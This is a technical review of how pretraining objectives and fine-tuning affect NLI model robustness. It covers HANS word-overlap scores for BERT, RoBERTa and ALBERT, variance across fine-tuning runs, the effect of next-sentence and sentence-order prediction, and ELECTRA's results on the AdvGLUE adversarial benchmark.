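A model that ignores word order can still do well on ordinary NLI data, because a premise usually entails a hypothesis made up of its own words. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs in MNLI's training data where this shortcut gives the right answer and only 261 where it fails, and they built HANS to measure how much models depend on it. Most of the available HANS scores come from BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which were all pretrained mainly to predict masked words, so these scores show how much results can change while the main objective stays the same.

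### How HANS works

HANS targets three shortcuts, which McCoy and colleagues call heuristics. For each one, the table gives an example where the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

| Heuristic | The model assumes that a premise entails… | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made up of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
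| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | any complete unit of its grammatical structure | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

Every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence also overlaps with the premise. To keep the categories separate, McCoy and colleagues excluded from each category any example that also fit a narrower one. They wrote ten sentence templates per heuristic, five where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. A program generated 1,000 examples from each template, 30,000 in total. The sentences remain plausible when the subject and object are swapped, so a model can't infer the answer from whether doctors are more likely to pay actors than actors are to pay doctors.

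HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction are hard to tell apart in its sentence pairs. For example, "The judge helped the actor" leaves open whether the actor also helped the judge, but many readers would assume the actor did not, so "The actor helped the judge" could be labeled either neutral or contradiction. A model fine-tuned on MNLI still predicts one of three labels, so researchers take its highest-scoring label and count both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment.

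Half of the examples are entailed, so overall accuracy is:

HANS accuracy = (E + N) / 2

E is accuracy on the entailed examples, and N is accuracy on the others. A model that always answers "entailment" has an E of 100% and an N of 0%, so it scores 50% overall. A model that guesses also scores 50%, however often it guesses "entailment", because it loses on one half what it gains on the other. You therefore need both E and N to tell a model that relies on the shortcut from one that guesses.

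People find HANS harder than MNLI. Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS, and three linguists averaged 97%. The workers did about equally well on entailed examples (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), so the word-overlap shortcut doesn't seem to explain their mistakes. These figures exclude the 105 of 200 workers who failed simple control questions.

### BERT's original result

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of BERT on MNLI, where it reached 84% accuracy. Its HANS scores were as follows.

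| Correct label | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 95% | 99% | 98% |
| Non-entailment | 16% | 4% | 16% |

These average about 55%. Three older networks without BERT's pretraining averaged 50–51%, so BERT did slightly better, mostly on lexical overlap and constituents. It got 39% of the non-entailed overlap examples with "and" right. It got none right where the hypothesis swaps subject and object, and none of the passives like the one about the doctor and the actor.

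BERT can learn to do much better. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples from the same templates to the MNLI training data, its accuracy rounded to 100% in all six categories, and its MNLI score stayed about the same. Some of this improvement may come from memorising the templates. When they withheld some templates from the added data, BERT scored 0% on entailed passives, apparently because it had learned from the remaining non-entailed passives that a passive premise means non-entailment.

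Even so, the experiment suggests that training on MNLI does little to discourage the shortcut. The 261 counterexamples make up less than 0.1% of the training data. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, and the negation is itself a simple clue to the label. The score on HANS after training on MNLI thus depends partly on how well a model learns from rare examples, which pretraining could plausibly affect.

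HANS also differs from the "word overlap" stress test on which XLNet beat the masked models. That test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which reduces its word overlap with the premise, whereas in HANS the overlap is complete. XLNet's lead on the stress test is therefore weak evidence about how it would do on HANS.

### Scores by model size

Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned ten masked models of different sizes on MNLI. They used two training programs, Hugging Face's standard one and their own. The table gives mean percentage accuracy over three runs with the standard program and three to sixteen with their own.

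| Model | Parameters | MNLI, standard | HANS, standard | MNLI, own | HANS, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | 64.5 | 50.0 | 67.4 | 50.0 |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 million | 72.3 | 51.0 | 76.3 | 52.3 |
| BERT-small | 29.1 million | 76.5 | 50.4 | 78.4 | 51.1 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 million | 79.6 | 51.0 | 80.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 83.7 | 54.0 | 84.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 85.9 | 72.0 | 86.5 | 77.8 |
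| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 87.5 | 73.1 | 87.5 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 90.3 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 82.1 |
| ALBERT-base | 11 million | 83.1 | 66.6 | 84.2 | 69.2 |
| ALBERT-large | 17 million | 85.1 | 70.6 | 85.5 | 70.5 |

The four smallest BERT models score about 50% on HANS, although their MNLI scores differ by 15 points. With the standard fine-tuning program, the big improvement comes between BERT-base and BERT-large, which are 18 points apart on HANS but only two on MNLI. With the researchers' own program, it comes between BERT-medium and BERT-base. There seems to be a minimum size for progress on HANS, but it depends on how the model is fine-tuned.

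These scores also show how the absolute drop favours weak models. With the standard program, BERT-tiny drops 14.5 points from MNLI to HANS and BERT-base drops 29.8, even though BERT-tiny has learned nothing that helps on HANS.

ALBERT-base scores 16 points higher on HANS than BERT-small with fewer than half as many parameters, which suggests that size is not all that matters. Bhargava and colleagues conclude that sharing parameters between layers works well, but because of this sharing, ALBERT does more computation than its parameter count suggests. The gain from ALBERT-base to ALBERT-large is less certain than the gains for BERT and RoBERTa. It is 4.0 points with the standard program and 1.3 with the other, and both figures come from only a few runs whose results varied considerably.

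BERT-large and RoBERTa-base are the most useful pair to compare for the question of objectives. RoBERTa-base has just over a third as many parameters, yet it matches BERT-large on HANS with both programs. With the standard program it is 1.1 points ahead, which is less than the standard error of the gap (about 1.3 points), and with the other program the two are 0.1 points apart. They also tied at 57.2%, in single runs, when researchers kept the pretrained parameters fixed and trained only adapters, which are small networks inserted into each layer.

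BERT-large and RoBERTa-base were both pretrained by masking, so that objective can't explain how the smaller RoBERTa-base keeps up. RoBERTa had about ten times as much text, longer training and no next sentence prediction, and any of these might have made up for its smaller size. Separating their effects would take ablations that change one factor at a time. Bhargava and colleagues add that this copy of RoBERTa-base may have turned out better than this copy of BERT-large by chance.

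Models of the same size differ too. With the standard program, RoBERTa-base beats BERT-base by 19 points on HANS, and RoBERTa-large beats BERT-large by 8. The masked models in the table score from 50% to 82%, so we could learn very little about the effect of a permutation or replaced-token objective from a model that scored, say, 75%.

Fine-tuning details can matter as much as the choice of model. BERT-base scores 15 points higher with Bhargava and colleagues' own fine-tuning program than with the standard one, even though its MNLI score is almost the same. They say the architecture is identical and suspect that batch size affects how much the runs vary. ALBERT-base beats BERT-base by 12.6 points with the standard program but by only 0.2 points with the other, so the larger lead may not be evidence that sentence order prediction is better than next sentence prediction.

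Scores from other studies differ as well. *Guide the Learner* (2023) reports 62.9% for BERT-base, between Bhargava and colleagues' two values. For RoBERTa-large, *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) reports 75.7%, several points below both of their values for that model. Comparing HANS scores from different papers is therefore risky, even if the models have the same MNLI accuracy.

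### The effect of longer fine-tuning

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, tested the lexical-overlap part of HANS after one and after six epochs of fine-tuning on MNLI. An epoch is one pass through the training data. They ran each model six times and report medians. Their measure of reliance on the shortcut is:

HEUR = E − N

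A model that always answers "entailment" has a HEUR of 100, and lower values are meant to be better. The last column of the table shows the average accuracy, calculated from E and N.

| Model | Epochs | MNLI | E | N | HEUR | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 | 50.5 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 | 52.8 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 63.5 | 59.4 |
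| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 | 75.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 89.7 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 | 90.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 4.2 | 96.0 |

Longer fine-tuning reduces HEUR for every model, and the large version of each model has a lower HEUR than the base version. MNLI accuracy hardly reflects these improvements. Between the first and sixth epochs, RoBERTa-base gains 1.2 points on MNLI but 33 points in average accuracy on the overlap examples. Someone who stops fine-tuning when MNLI accuracy levels off could easily end up with a model that still relies on the shortcut.

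HEUR can exaggerate the improvement, however. For BERT-base it falls by 75 points, but almost half of that drop comes from lower accuracy on entailed examples. After six epochs, BERT-base predicts "entailment" less often but is barely better at distinguishing entailed examples from the rest, and its average accuracy rises by only 2.3 points and remains close to 50%. HEUR also ranks BERT-large ahead of RoBERTa-base after six epochs, although RoBERTa-base is more accurate on both halves of the test.

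In this experiment, BERT-large leads RoBERTa-base by 4.8 points in average accuracy after one epoch, but RoBERTa-base leads by 12.1 points after six. Bhargava and colleagues found the two models tied, but that result may depend on how long they fine-tuned the models or on their testing all three heuristics. Comparing two pretraining objectives after a single fixed number of epochs could also produce a misleading ranking.

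Longer fine-tuning probably helps because of the rare counterexamples in MNLI. Bhargava and colleagues cite earlier work by Lifu Tu and others, who found that these examples take longer to learn and that longer fine-tuning doesn't help without them.

Bandel and colleagues suspect that larger models learn better from rare examples because of their pretraining. To test this, they collected 3,000 sentences from new Wikipedia articles, ranked them by probability using several GPT-2 models, and measured the perplexity of BERT and RoBERTa on the most probable fifth and the least probable fifth. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. BERT-large's perplexity was 4% lower than BERT-base's on the probable sentences and 15% lower on the improbable ones. RoBERTa-large's was 8% lower than RoBERTa-base's on the probable sentences and 33%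 lower on the improbable ones.

This fits their explanation, but the evidence is indirect. Predicting words in unusual sentences is a different skill from learning a rule from a few labelled examples, and the experiment doesn't show that the two are related. It would be more convincing to give models of different sizes the same small number of counterexamples and measure how quickly each model learns from them.

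A model with a better HANS score can still be biased towards "entailment". Bhargava and colleagues took MNLI training examples for which the predictions of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base had remained uncertain, and introduced typos into 30% of the content words. Accuracy on the entailed examples rose by 12 to 36 points, depending on the model and the kind of typo, while accuracy on the contradictions fell by 8 to 29. The models shifted towards "entailment" even though the typos should have reduced the visible overlap between the sentences. A model that does fairly well on clean HANS sentences might therefore fall back on the shortcut when the text is noisy.

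### One hundred runs of the same model

Individual runs vary widely around all these averages. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times for three epochs each. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples.

Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI development data, and two runs gave the same label to 93% of the examples on average. But accuracy on the non-entailed overlap examples in HANS ranged from 5% to 55%. For pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

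| HANS examples | Minimum | Maximum | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, non-entailed | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Subsequence, non-entailed | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Constituent, non-entailed | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |
| All three entailed categories | 93 | 100 | 96–99 | 0–1 |

Most of the variation is thus in one of the six categories. McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that many solutions fit MNLI's own examples about equally well, and that small differences at the start of training determine which one a run reaches. BERT's original score of 16% in the overlap category is one standard deviation below the mean of these runs, so it was somewhat low but not unusual.

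From these figures one can work out how large a gap between two models has to be before it means much. Suppose that both models vary equally between runs, with standard deviation s, and that researchers average n runs of each. The standard error of the gap is then:

standard error = s × √(2/n)

s is 12 points for non-entailed overlap. It is about 2 for HANS as a whole if the six categories vary independently, and up to 3.3 if they all rise and fall together. Bhargava and colleagues measured an s of 4 for BERT-base over 16 runs with their own program. The table shows the resulting standard errors in points.

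| Runs per model | Non-entailed overlap (s = 12) | HANS overall (s = 2) | HANS overall (s = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A gap between two models should be about twice its standard error before we take it seriously. With one run per model, that means roughly 34 points on non-entailed overlap, or 6 to 11 points on HANS overall. Two runs of the same BERT could easily differ by 20 points on non-entailed overlap, and anyone who thought they were models with different objectives would probably attribute the difference to the objective. Detecting a true difference of 5 points in that category would take about 46 runs of each model.

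The instability also affects RoBERTa and XLNet. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned each model ten times and compared the variation on HANS with that on matched MNLI, adjusting for the sizes of the two test sets. The standard deviation on HANS was 18 times as large as on MNLI for BERT-large, 10 times for RoBERTa-large and 11 times for XLNet-large. Among the base models, XLNet had the lowest ratio, at 7, compared with 11 for BERT and 15 for RoBERTa. But the ratios for XLNet-large and RoBERTa-large are so similar that there is little sign that permutation modelling makes fine-tuning more stable.

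As in the stress-test experiments, fine-tuning the same pretrained model repeatedly does not measure the variation between pretraining runs. The sample size for a claim about objectives is therefore the number of separately pretrained models, and most released models were pretrained only once.

### Models with other objectives

Reliable HANS scores for ELECTRA and DeBERTaV3 fine-tuned on MNLI don't seem to be available. Zhou and colleagues tested XLNet, but they fine-tuned on both SNLI and MNLI and mainly studied how much the scores vary, so their results can't simply be added to Bhargava and colleagues' table.

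In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 19 fine-tuned models, including ELECTRA and XLNet, on data from outside their training sets. HANS is one of the 15 test sets, but they fine-tuned the models for it on the small RTE dataset instead of MNLI. ELECTRA-large had the best average over all eight tasks, 74.6% compared with 71.6% for RoBERTa-large. This average also covers tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews, so it can't show whether ELECTRA relies less on word overlap.

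Bandel and colleagues provide more direct evidence about ELECTRA from a different task. They fine-tuned ELECTRA and RoBERTa to recognise paraphrases among questions on Quora, then tested them on PAWS, a dataset of pairs that share most of their words, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" After six epochs, ELECTRA-large correctly rejected 42.0% of the pairs that weren't paraphrases, and RoBERTa-large 23.9%. The base versions rejected 35.1% and 21.9%. On the true paraphrases, ELECTRA was only about one point worse than RoBERTa at either size.

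ELECTRA-large and RoBERTa-large are similar in parameter count and pretraining compute, so this comparison is fairer than most. The 18-point gap is too large to be due to the choice of test pairs alone. Learning to spot replaced words may make a model more sensitive to small differences between sentences.

ELECTRA's advantage over RoBERTa didn't carry over consistently to reading comprehension. Bandel and colleagues wrote questions that share many words with a passage, but the passage doesn't answer about half of them. Among models trained to mark the answer in the passage, ELECTRA-large was 2.8 points better than RoBERTa-large at recognising the unanswerable questions, but ELECTRA-base was 6.6 points worse than RoBERTa-base. There were only 174 unanswerable questions, so these gaps could be due to chance.

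## Whether sentence-level pretraining tasks help

BERT's pretraining included next sentence prediction (NSP) partly because NLI requires a model to compare two sentences. In NSP, the model decides whether one text segment follows another. ALBERT's pretraining included sentence order prediction (SOP), in which the model decides whether two consecutive segments are in the right order. In later experiments, neither task changes MNLI accuracy much, although both seem to help on very small inference datasets. Evidence from hard test sets is scarce, but the most direct result suggests that NSP makes a model somewhat less robust.

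### Why the BERT and RoBERTa experiments disagreed

Devlin and colleagues pretrained a second BERT-base without next sentence prediction (NSP), using the same data and settings. Its accuracy on MNLI was 83.9%, compared with 84.4% for the standard version. The drop was larger on QNLI, where a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (84.9% against 88.4%). On paraphrase and sentiment tasks, the two versions scored within 0.2 points of each other. Devlin and colleagues concluded that NSP was very useful for inference and question answering.

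Liu and colleagues found the opposite when they developed RoBERTa. They pretrained models of the same size on BERT's training text, each with one of four input formats. The table gives the median accuracy over five runs on matched MNLI and on RACE, a reading test drawn from English exams in China.

| Input format | Content of one input | NSP | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment pair | Two segments, often of several sentences, from one document or two | yes | 84.0 | 64.2 |
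| Sentence pair | Two single sentences, from one document or two | yes | 82.9 | 63.0 |
| Full sentences | Continuous text of up to 512 tokens, which may run on into the next document | no | 84.7 | 64.8 |
| Document sentences | Continuous text from a single document | no | 84.7 | 65.6 |

Models pretrained without next-sentence prediction (NSP) scored 0.7 points higher on MNLI than the model that used BERT's original format, which includes NSP. But the two formats with NSP differ by 1.1 points, so how the text is divided matters at least as much. Liu and colleagues suspect that single sentences are too short for a model to learn how distant parts of a text relate.

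The RoBERTa models without NSP also had longer stretches of continuous text to learn from, so the experiment measured the combined effect of removing the loss and changing the input format. Liu and colleagues suggest that Devlin and colleagues may have removed only the NSP loss and kept the paired segments, in which case the BERT experiment measured the effect of the loss alone.

### Separating the loss from the input format

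To tell these effects apart, researchers need a third model, which reads paired segments but has no NSP loss. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz (2020), in *On Losses for Modern Language Models*, trained one, along with a model on continuous text and a model with both paired segments and NSP. The total effect then has two parts:

effect of adding NSP = effect of splitting the text + effect of the NSP loss

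All three models were the size of BERT-base and were trained on 10 billion tokens, about a fourteenth as many as BERT. Splitting the text clearly lowered scores, most of all on inference tasks. Adding the NSP loss recovered some of this drop on inference tasks, mainly early in training, but did not help on other tasks. By the end of training, the model with continuous text and no NSP scored highest.

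This would explain both earlier results if Devlin and colleagues kept the paired segments. The NSP loss helps a model trained on split text, but training on continuous text without NSP works better still.

Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz also ran the whole pretraining five times with NSP and five times without. The average GLUE score was 77.5 with NSP and 78.1 without, with standard deviations of about 0.2. The gap is small but very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003 after correction for multiple tests). Most comparisons of objectives use only one pretrained model per objective, so few are this well supported. However, the average includes tasks other than inference.

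### Harder tasks about pairs of segments

NSP may be a poor choice of sentence-level task. Lan and colleagues found that ALBERT scored 81.5% on MNLI when pretrained with no sentence-level task, 81.6% with NSP and 82.0% with SOP. SOP's half-point gain equals the gain from NSP in the original BERT experiment.

Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz tested 14 additional tasks, seven about individual tokens and seven about sentences. The table gives accuracy on three inference datasets for every sentence-level task and the best token-level task.

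| Added task | What the model learns to predict | MNLI | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Masked words only | 80.3 | 86.7 | 60.6 |
| NSP | Whether the second segment follows the first | 79.9 | 86.0 | 58.1 |
| Sentence distance | Whether the second segment follows directly, comes from elsewhere in the document or comes from another one | 79.9 | 87.8 | 62.5 |
| Adjacent sentence | Whether the second segment follows, precedes or comes from another document | 80.4 | 88.9 | 68.2 |
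| Sentence order | Whether two segments are in the right order | 80.9 | 89.2 | 66.1 |
| Sentence corruption | Whether a sentence contains altered words | 80.4 | 87.6 | 59.2 |
| Quick Thoughts variant | Which sentence in a batch continues a given one | 81.6 | 88.7 | 63.5 |
| FastSent variant | A sentence vector close to the word vectors of the neighbouring sentence | 81.9 | 88.4 | 59.2 |
| Word importance (token-level) | How characteristic each word is of its document | 81.2 | 89.4 | 63.2 |

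The added tasks change MNLI accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.6 points. The word-importance task doesn't involve pairs of sentences, yet it raises accuracy by 0.9 points on MNLI and 2.7 on QNLI, slightly more than the sentence-order task does. So an improvement on NLI needn't come from practice at comparing sentences.

Gains from different pretraining tasks can accumulate. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz combined masking with sentence order, word importance and the Quick Thoughts variant to train a model on 32 billion tokens. It scored 83.8% on the MNLI test set, two points more than a model trained for equally long on masking alone. It also beat the original BERT-base on the GLUE average with less than a quarter of the training, but scored 0.8 points lower on MNLI.

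Sentence order prediction and adjacent sentence prediction stand out on RTE, where they raise accuracy by 5.5 and 7.6 points. Those gains amount to only about 15 and 21 more correct answers on the 277 development examples, and each score comes from the best of three fine-tuning runs. They would be weak evidence on their own, but other studies have found similar gains.

### Larger gains on small datasets

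In *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape*, Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues (2023) compared masked models of roughly BERT-base size pretrained on the British National Corpus, a collection of late 20th-century British writing and speech. The models had the same training text, vocabulary, architecture and number of training steps. The table gives mean accuracy over five fine-tuning runs.

| Dataset | Training examples | Masking only | With NSP | With SOP |
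|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (matched) | 392,702 | 85.1 | 85.2 | 84.7 |
| QNLI | 104,743 | 90.0 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
| RTE | 2,490 | 60.7 | 66.5 | 69.7 |
| CommitmentBank | 250 | 76.1 | 82.9 | 83.6 |

The sentence-level tasks make almost no difference on the two large datasets and add six to nine points on the two small ones. CommitmentBank, an inference dataset about whether a speaker is committed to a claim, has only 56 development examples, so its results are rough, but the overall pattern is clear enough.

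Samuel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that NSP is unnecessary and that SOP lowers performance overall. They base this on a summary table with four GLUE tasks, HANS and two tests of linguistic knowledge. The four GLUE tasks don't include RTE, and their average hardly differs between the three models (88.2 for masking alone, 88.6 with NSP and 88.3 with SOP). The appendix reports 14 language understanding tasks, including RTE and CommitmentBank, where the average is 73.6 for masking alone, 76.7 with NSP and 76.2 with SOP. These gains are larger than those from masking whole words or longer spans, so the sentence-level tasks look more useful than Samuel and colleagues conclude.

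One plausible reason is that masking alone does not directly train the classification token's vector, which the classifier uses to predict the NLI label. A sentence-level task trains this vector to compare two segments before fine-tuning starts. MNLI has enough labelled pairs to teach this comparison from scratch, but a few hundred or a few thousand pairs may not be enough. Di Liello (2023), in *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers*, reports a similar pattern for fact verification and choosing the sentence that answers a question. He further trained released models to recognise whether pieces of text came from the same paragraph or document, and the gains were largest when labelled data were limited.

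One result counts against this explanation. Li and Zhao (2021), in *Pre-training Universal Language Representation*, gave the released BERT-base further training with masking alone, masking and NSP, or masking and SOP. On RTE, the three versions scored 66.6%, 66.1% and 66.5%, and the unmodified BERT scored 67.1%. On matched MNLI, the versions with NSP and SOP scored 0.4 and 0.5 points lower than the version with masking alone.

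But the released BERT had already been trained on NSP, so the "masking alone" version had been too. The extra training was also short, at 10 million examples, compared with about 256 million sequences in BERT's original pretraining. The experiment shows that a little more training on sentence pairs adds nothing to a model that has already had plenty. It is much less informative about a model trained without any such task from the start.

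### How NSP could reward word overlap

All the results so far concern clean accuracy, but NSP might do more harm on hard sets. Consecutive segments usually share names and topic words, so a model can solve many NSP examples by checking for shared words. It may then start fine-tuning with a tendency to treat overlap as a sign that two texts belong together. Fine-tuning on MNLI would do little to correct this tendency, which would lower accuracy on HANS, the test set for the word-overlap shortcut.

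An experiment by Lan and colleagues supports the first part of this argument. They tested whether the ALBERT version trained on NSP could tell if two segments were in the right order. Its accuracy was 52.0%, barely above chance, whereas the version trained on SOP could solve NSP reasonably well. NSP had evidently taught the model very little about sentence order. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model relied on shared words or on the general topic. Running a simple word-overlap classifier on NSP pairs would show how accurately the task can be solved from overlap alone.

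*Symmetric Regularization based BERT for Pair-wise Semantic Reasoning* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) makes the argument with the example of "X is beautiful" followed by "Y loves X". A model can guess that the two sentences belong together because "beautiful" and "loves" often occur near each other, without working out who loves whom. The paper therefore adds a third label to NSP for pairs in reverse order, which gives the adjacent sentence task in the table above.

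They claim that the new label forces a model to identify each person's role. This claim seems too strong, since the training data don't pair "Y loves X" with an altered sentence, such as "Y is beautiful", as a wrong answer. A model could often detect reversed order from other clues, such as a pronoun that appears before the name it refers to.

The Quick Thoughts and FastSent variants might be even worse in this respect, because they train a model to give neighbouring sentences similar vectors. They had the best MNLI scores of the 14 tasks, so their HANS scores would be a good test of whether a pretraining task can raise clean accuracy while lowering robustness.

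### Results on HANS

Samuel and colleagues also tested their models on HANS after fine-tuning them on MNLI. The table gives means and standard deviations over five fine-tuning runs, and includes models with more or less pretraining for comparison.

| Pretraining | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Masking only | 85.1 ± 0.2 | 64.4 ± 1.3 |
| Masking and NSP | 85.2 ± 0.3 | 60.5 ± 1.2 |
| Masking and SOP | 84.7 ± 0.1 | 64.2 ± 1.9 |
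| Masking of longer spans | 85.1 ± 0.2 | 65.6 ± 0.5 |
| Masking only, twice the steps | 85.2 ± 0.2 | 65.3 ± 1.1 |
| Masking only, half the steps | 84.4 ± 0.3 | 62.4 ± 0.8 |
| Masking only, a quarter of the steps | 83.8 ± 0.2 | 58.6 ± 1.3 |

Next-sentence prediction (NSP) lowers the HANS score by 3.9 points and leaves MNLI accuracy unchanged. Halving the length of pretraining lowers the HANS score by only 2.0 points. Sentence-order prediction (SOP), where shared words don't help the model, has almost no effect. These results are what one would expect if NSP rewards word overlap.

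The 3.9-point gap is almost five times its standard error, but that error only accounts for variation between fine-tuning runs. Samuel and colleagues pretrained one model per setting, so another pretraining run could give a different gap. The cause is also uncertain. Half of NSP inputs combine text from two unrelated documents, while SOP always uses continuous text, so the broken context could have caused the gap instead of the NSP loss. Testing a model with split text and no NSP loss on HANS, like the one Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz trained, would settle this. Separate scores for entailed and non-entailed examples would also help, because a stronger overlap shortcut should lower only the non-entailed scores.

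Xu and colleagues report a result that supports the same conclusion. Their best version of BERT also trained on pairs of sentences slightly further apart, with less confident labels for these pairs. In relative terms, its accuracy was 160% higher than BERT-base's on the non-entailed overlap examples in HANS and 20% higher on pairs with swapped people. Clean accuracy on matched MNLI rose by only 0.6 points.

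This evidence is weaker. The GLUE scores reported for BERT-base are identical to those of the released model, so the baseline probably had a different training recipe from the model it was compared with. The relative improvement is also less impressive than it sounds. If BERT-base started at 16%, as in the original HANS paper, a 160% increase would bring it to about 42%, which is within the range McCoy, Min and Linzen got by fine-tuning the same BERT repeatedly. Xu and colleagues also withdrew the paper from ACL 2020, a major conference.

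The two studies suggest that pretraining with a task about sentence order leads to better HANS results than plain NSP. Only Samuel and colleagues compared such a task with having no sentence-level task, and they found no advantage.

### Negation and irrelevant text

A sentence-level task can probably help on hard examples if its wrong answers resemble those examples. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) describes further pretraining on a version of next-sentence prediction that includes sentences with a negation added or removed. Nearly all the words stay the same, so word overlap is of little use in detecting the change. On CondaQA, a set of reading questions about negation, RoBERTa-base improved from 48.2% to 57.3%. With only added negations, or only removed ones, it gained less than two points. A model that sees changes in just one direction might learn to detect whether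 a negation is present without learning how it affects the meaning.

This effect is much larger than any of the sentence-level tasks had on MNLI, but the pretraining data were designed for the same difficulty that the test measures. The model wouldn't necessarily do better on typos or on HANS.

Ordinary NSP may also have a benefit that HANS doesn't measure. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) tested whether an unrelated passage would disturb BERT when it filled in a missing fact. BERT's NSP classifier rated few of these passages as natural continuations, and the passages it rated lower had less influence on the answer. The paper suggests that NSP taught BERT to ignore unrelated text.

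The evidence is only a correlation, and a passage on the right topic would affect the answer more anyway. Even if the explanation is right, it may not apply to the NLI stress tests. Those tests add phrases such as "and true is true" inside the premise or hypothesis, whereas NSP trains a model to judge whether two whole segments belong together.

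## Replaced-token detection under word substitution and on matched data

Sentence-level tasks are added to masking, whereas replaced-token detection (RTD), the objective of ELECTRA and DeBERTaV3, replaces it. Many attacks on NLI models swap words for plausible alternatives, much as RTD's generator does, so one might expect an RTD model to resist them better than one trained with masking.

ELECTRA scored below RoBERTa on AdvGLUE, a 2021 benchmark of adversarial examples, which does not support this. However, its scores on two of the inference tasks are so low that an error may have contributed. Experiments that isolate RTD more carefully measure only clean accuracy, and they find that RTD raises it.

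### How AdvGLUE selects its examples

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses 14 attack methods across five GLUE tasks: MNLI, RTE, QNLI, film-review sentiment and duplicate-question detection. Five of the methods change individual words, five rephrase sentences or add distracting text, and four supply hand-built examples, some from ANLI and the stress tests.

An attack program needs a model to attack while it searches for a damaging change. AdvGLUE used three of these surrogate models: a BERT, a RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTas. The selection worked as follows:

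1. Take ordinary examples from the GLUE development sets and attack one of the surrogates.
2. Keep an altered example only if it also fools the other two surrogates.
3. Discard it if the attack changed more than 15% of the words. For rephrased sentences, keep those closest in meaning to the original.
4. Show each remaining example to five workers. Keep it only if at least four agree on a label and that label is the original one.

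Only about 6% of the word-level attacks on MNLI that had fooled a surrogate survived. About 41% failed at step 2, 39% at step 3 and 14% at step 4. The human check seems to have worked. On the surviving attacks, a single worker agreed with the majority label 89% of the time on MNLI and 92% on RTE, so unclear sentences can't explain most of the models' errors.

Wang and colleagues skipped steps 2 to 4 for hand-built examples and examples with distracting phrases, because they considered those labels already reliable. These two groups make up 41% of the MNLI test set.

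### ELECTRA's scores under attack

The table gives percentage accuracy on ordinary development data and on AdvGLUE. The MNLI columns refer to matched data, and the averages cover all five tasks.

| Model | Objective | MNLI clean | MNLI attacked | RTE clean | RTE attacked | QNLI clean | QNLI attacked | Average clean | Average attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | MLM | 85.8 | 28.7 | 69.0 | 40.5 | 91.9 | 39.8 | 85.8 | 33.7 |
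| RoBERTa-Large | MLM | 89.7 | 50.8 | 86.6 | 45.4 | 94.1 | 52.5 | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| ELECTRA-Large | RTD | 90.7 | 14.6 | 90.3 | 23.0 | 95.2 | 57.5 | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| ALBERT-XXLarge | MLM | 89.3 | 51.8 | 88.5 | 73.0 | 95.3 | 63.8 | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| DeBERTa-Large | MLM | 91.0 | 58.4 | 90.3 | 78.9 | 94.9 | 57.9 | 92.7 | 60.9 |

ELECTRA has the highest average on clean data, 93.16%, but its average drops to 41.69% under attack, 8.5 points below RoBERTa's. The two models that score highest under attack, ALBERT and the first version of DeBERTa, were both pretrained with masked language modeling.

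ELECTRA's low score is more surprising because it wasn't one of the surrogates. Adversarial examples usually put the models used to create them at a disadvantage, and here those were BERT and RoBERTa. Wang and colleagues take ELECTRA's score as a sign that their examples expose weaknesses shared by different models, and that the selection is therefore fair. The score does suggest that the examples are hard for more than just the surrogates. But ALBERT and DeBERTa, which weren't surrogates either, score well above RoBERTa, so RoBERTa may still have been at some disadvantage.

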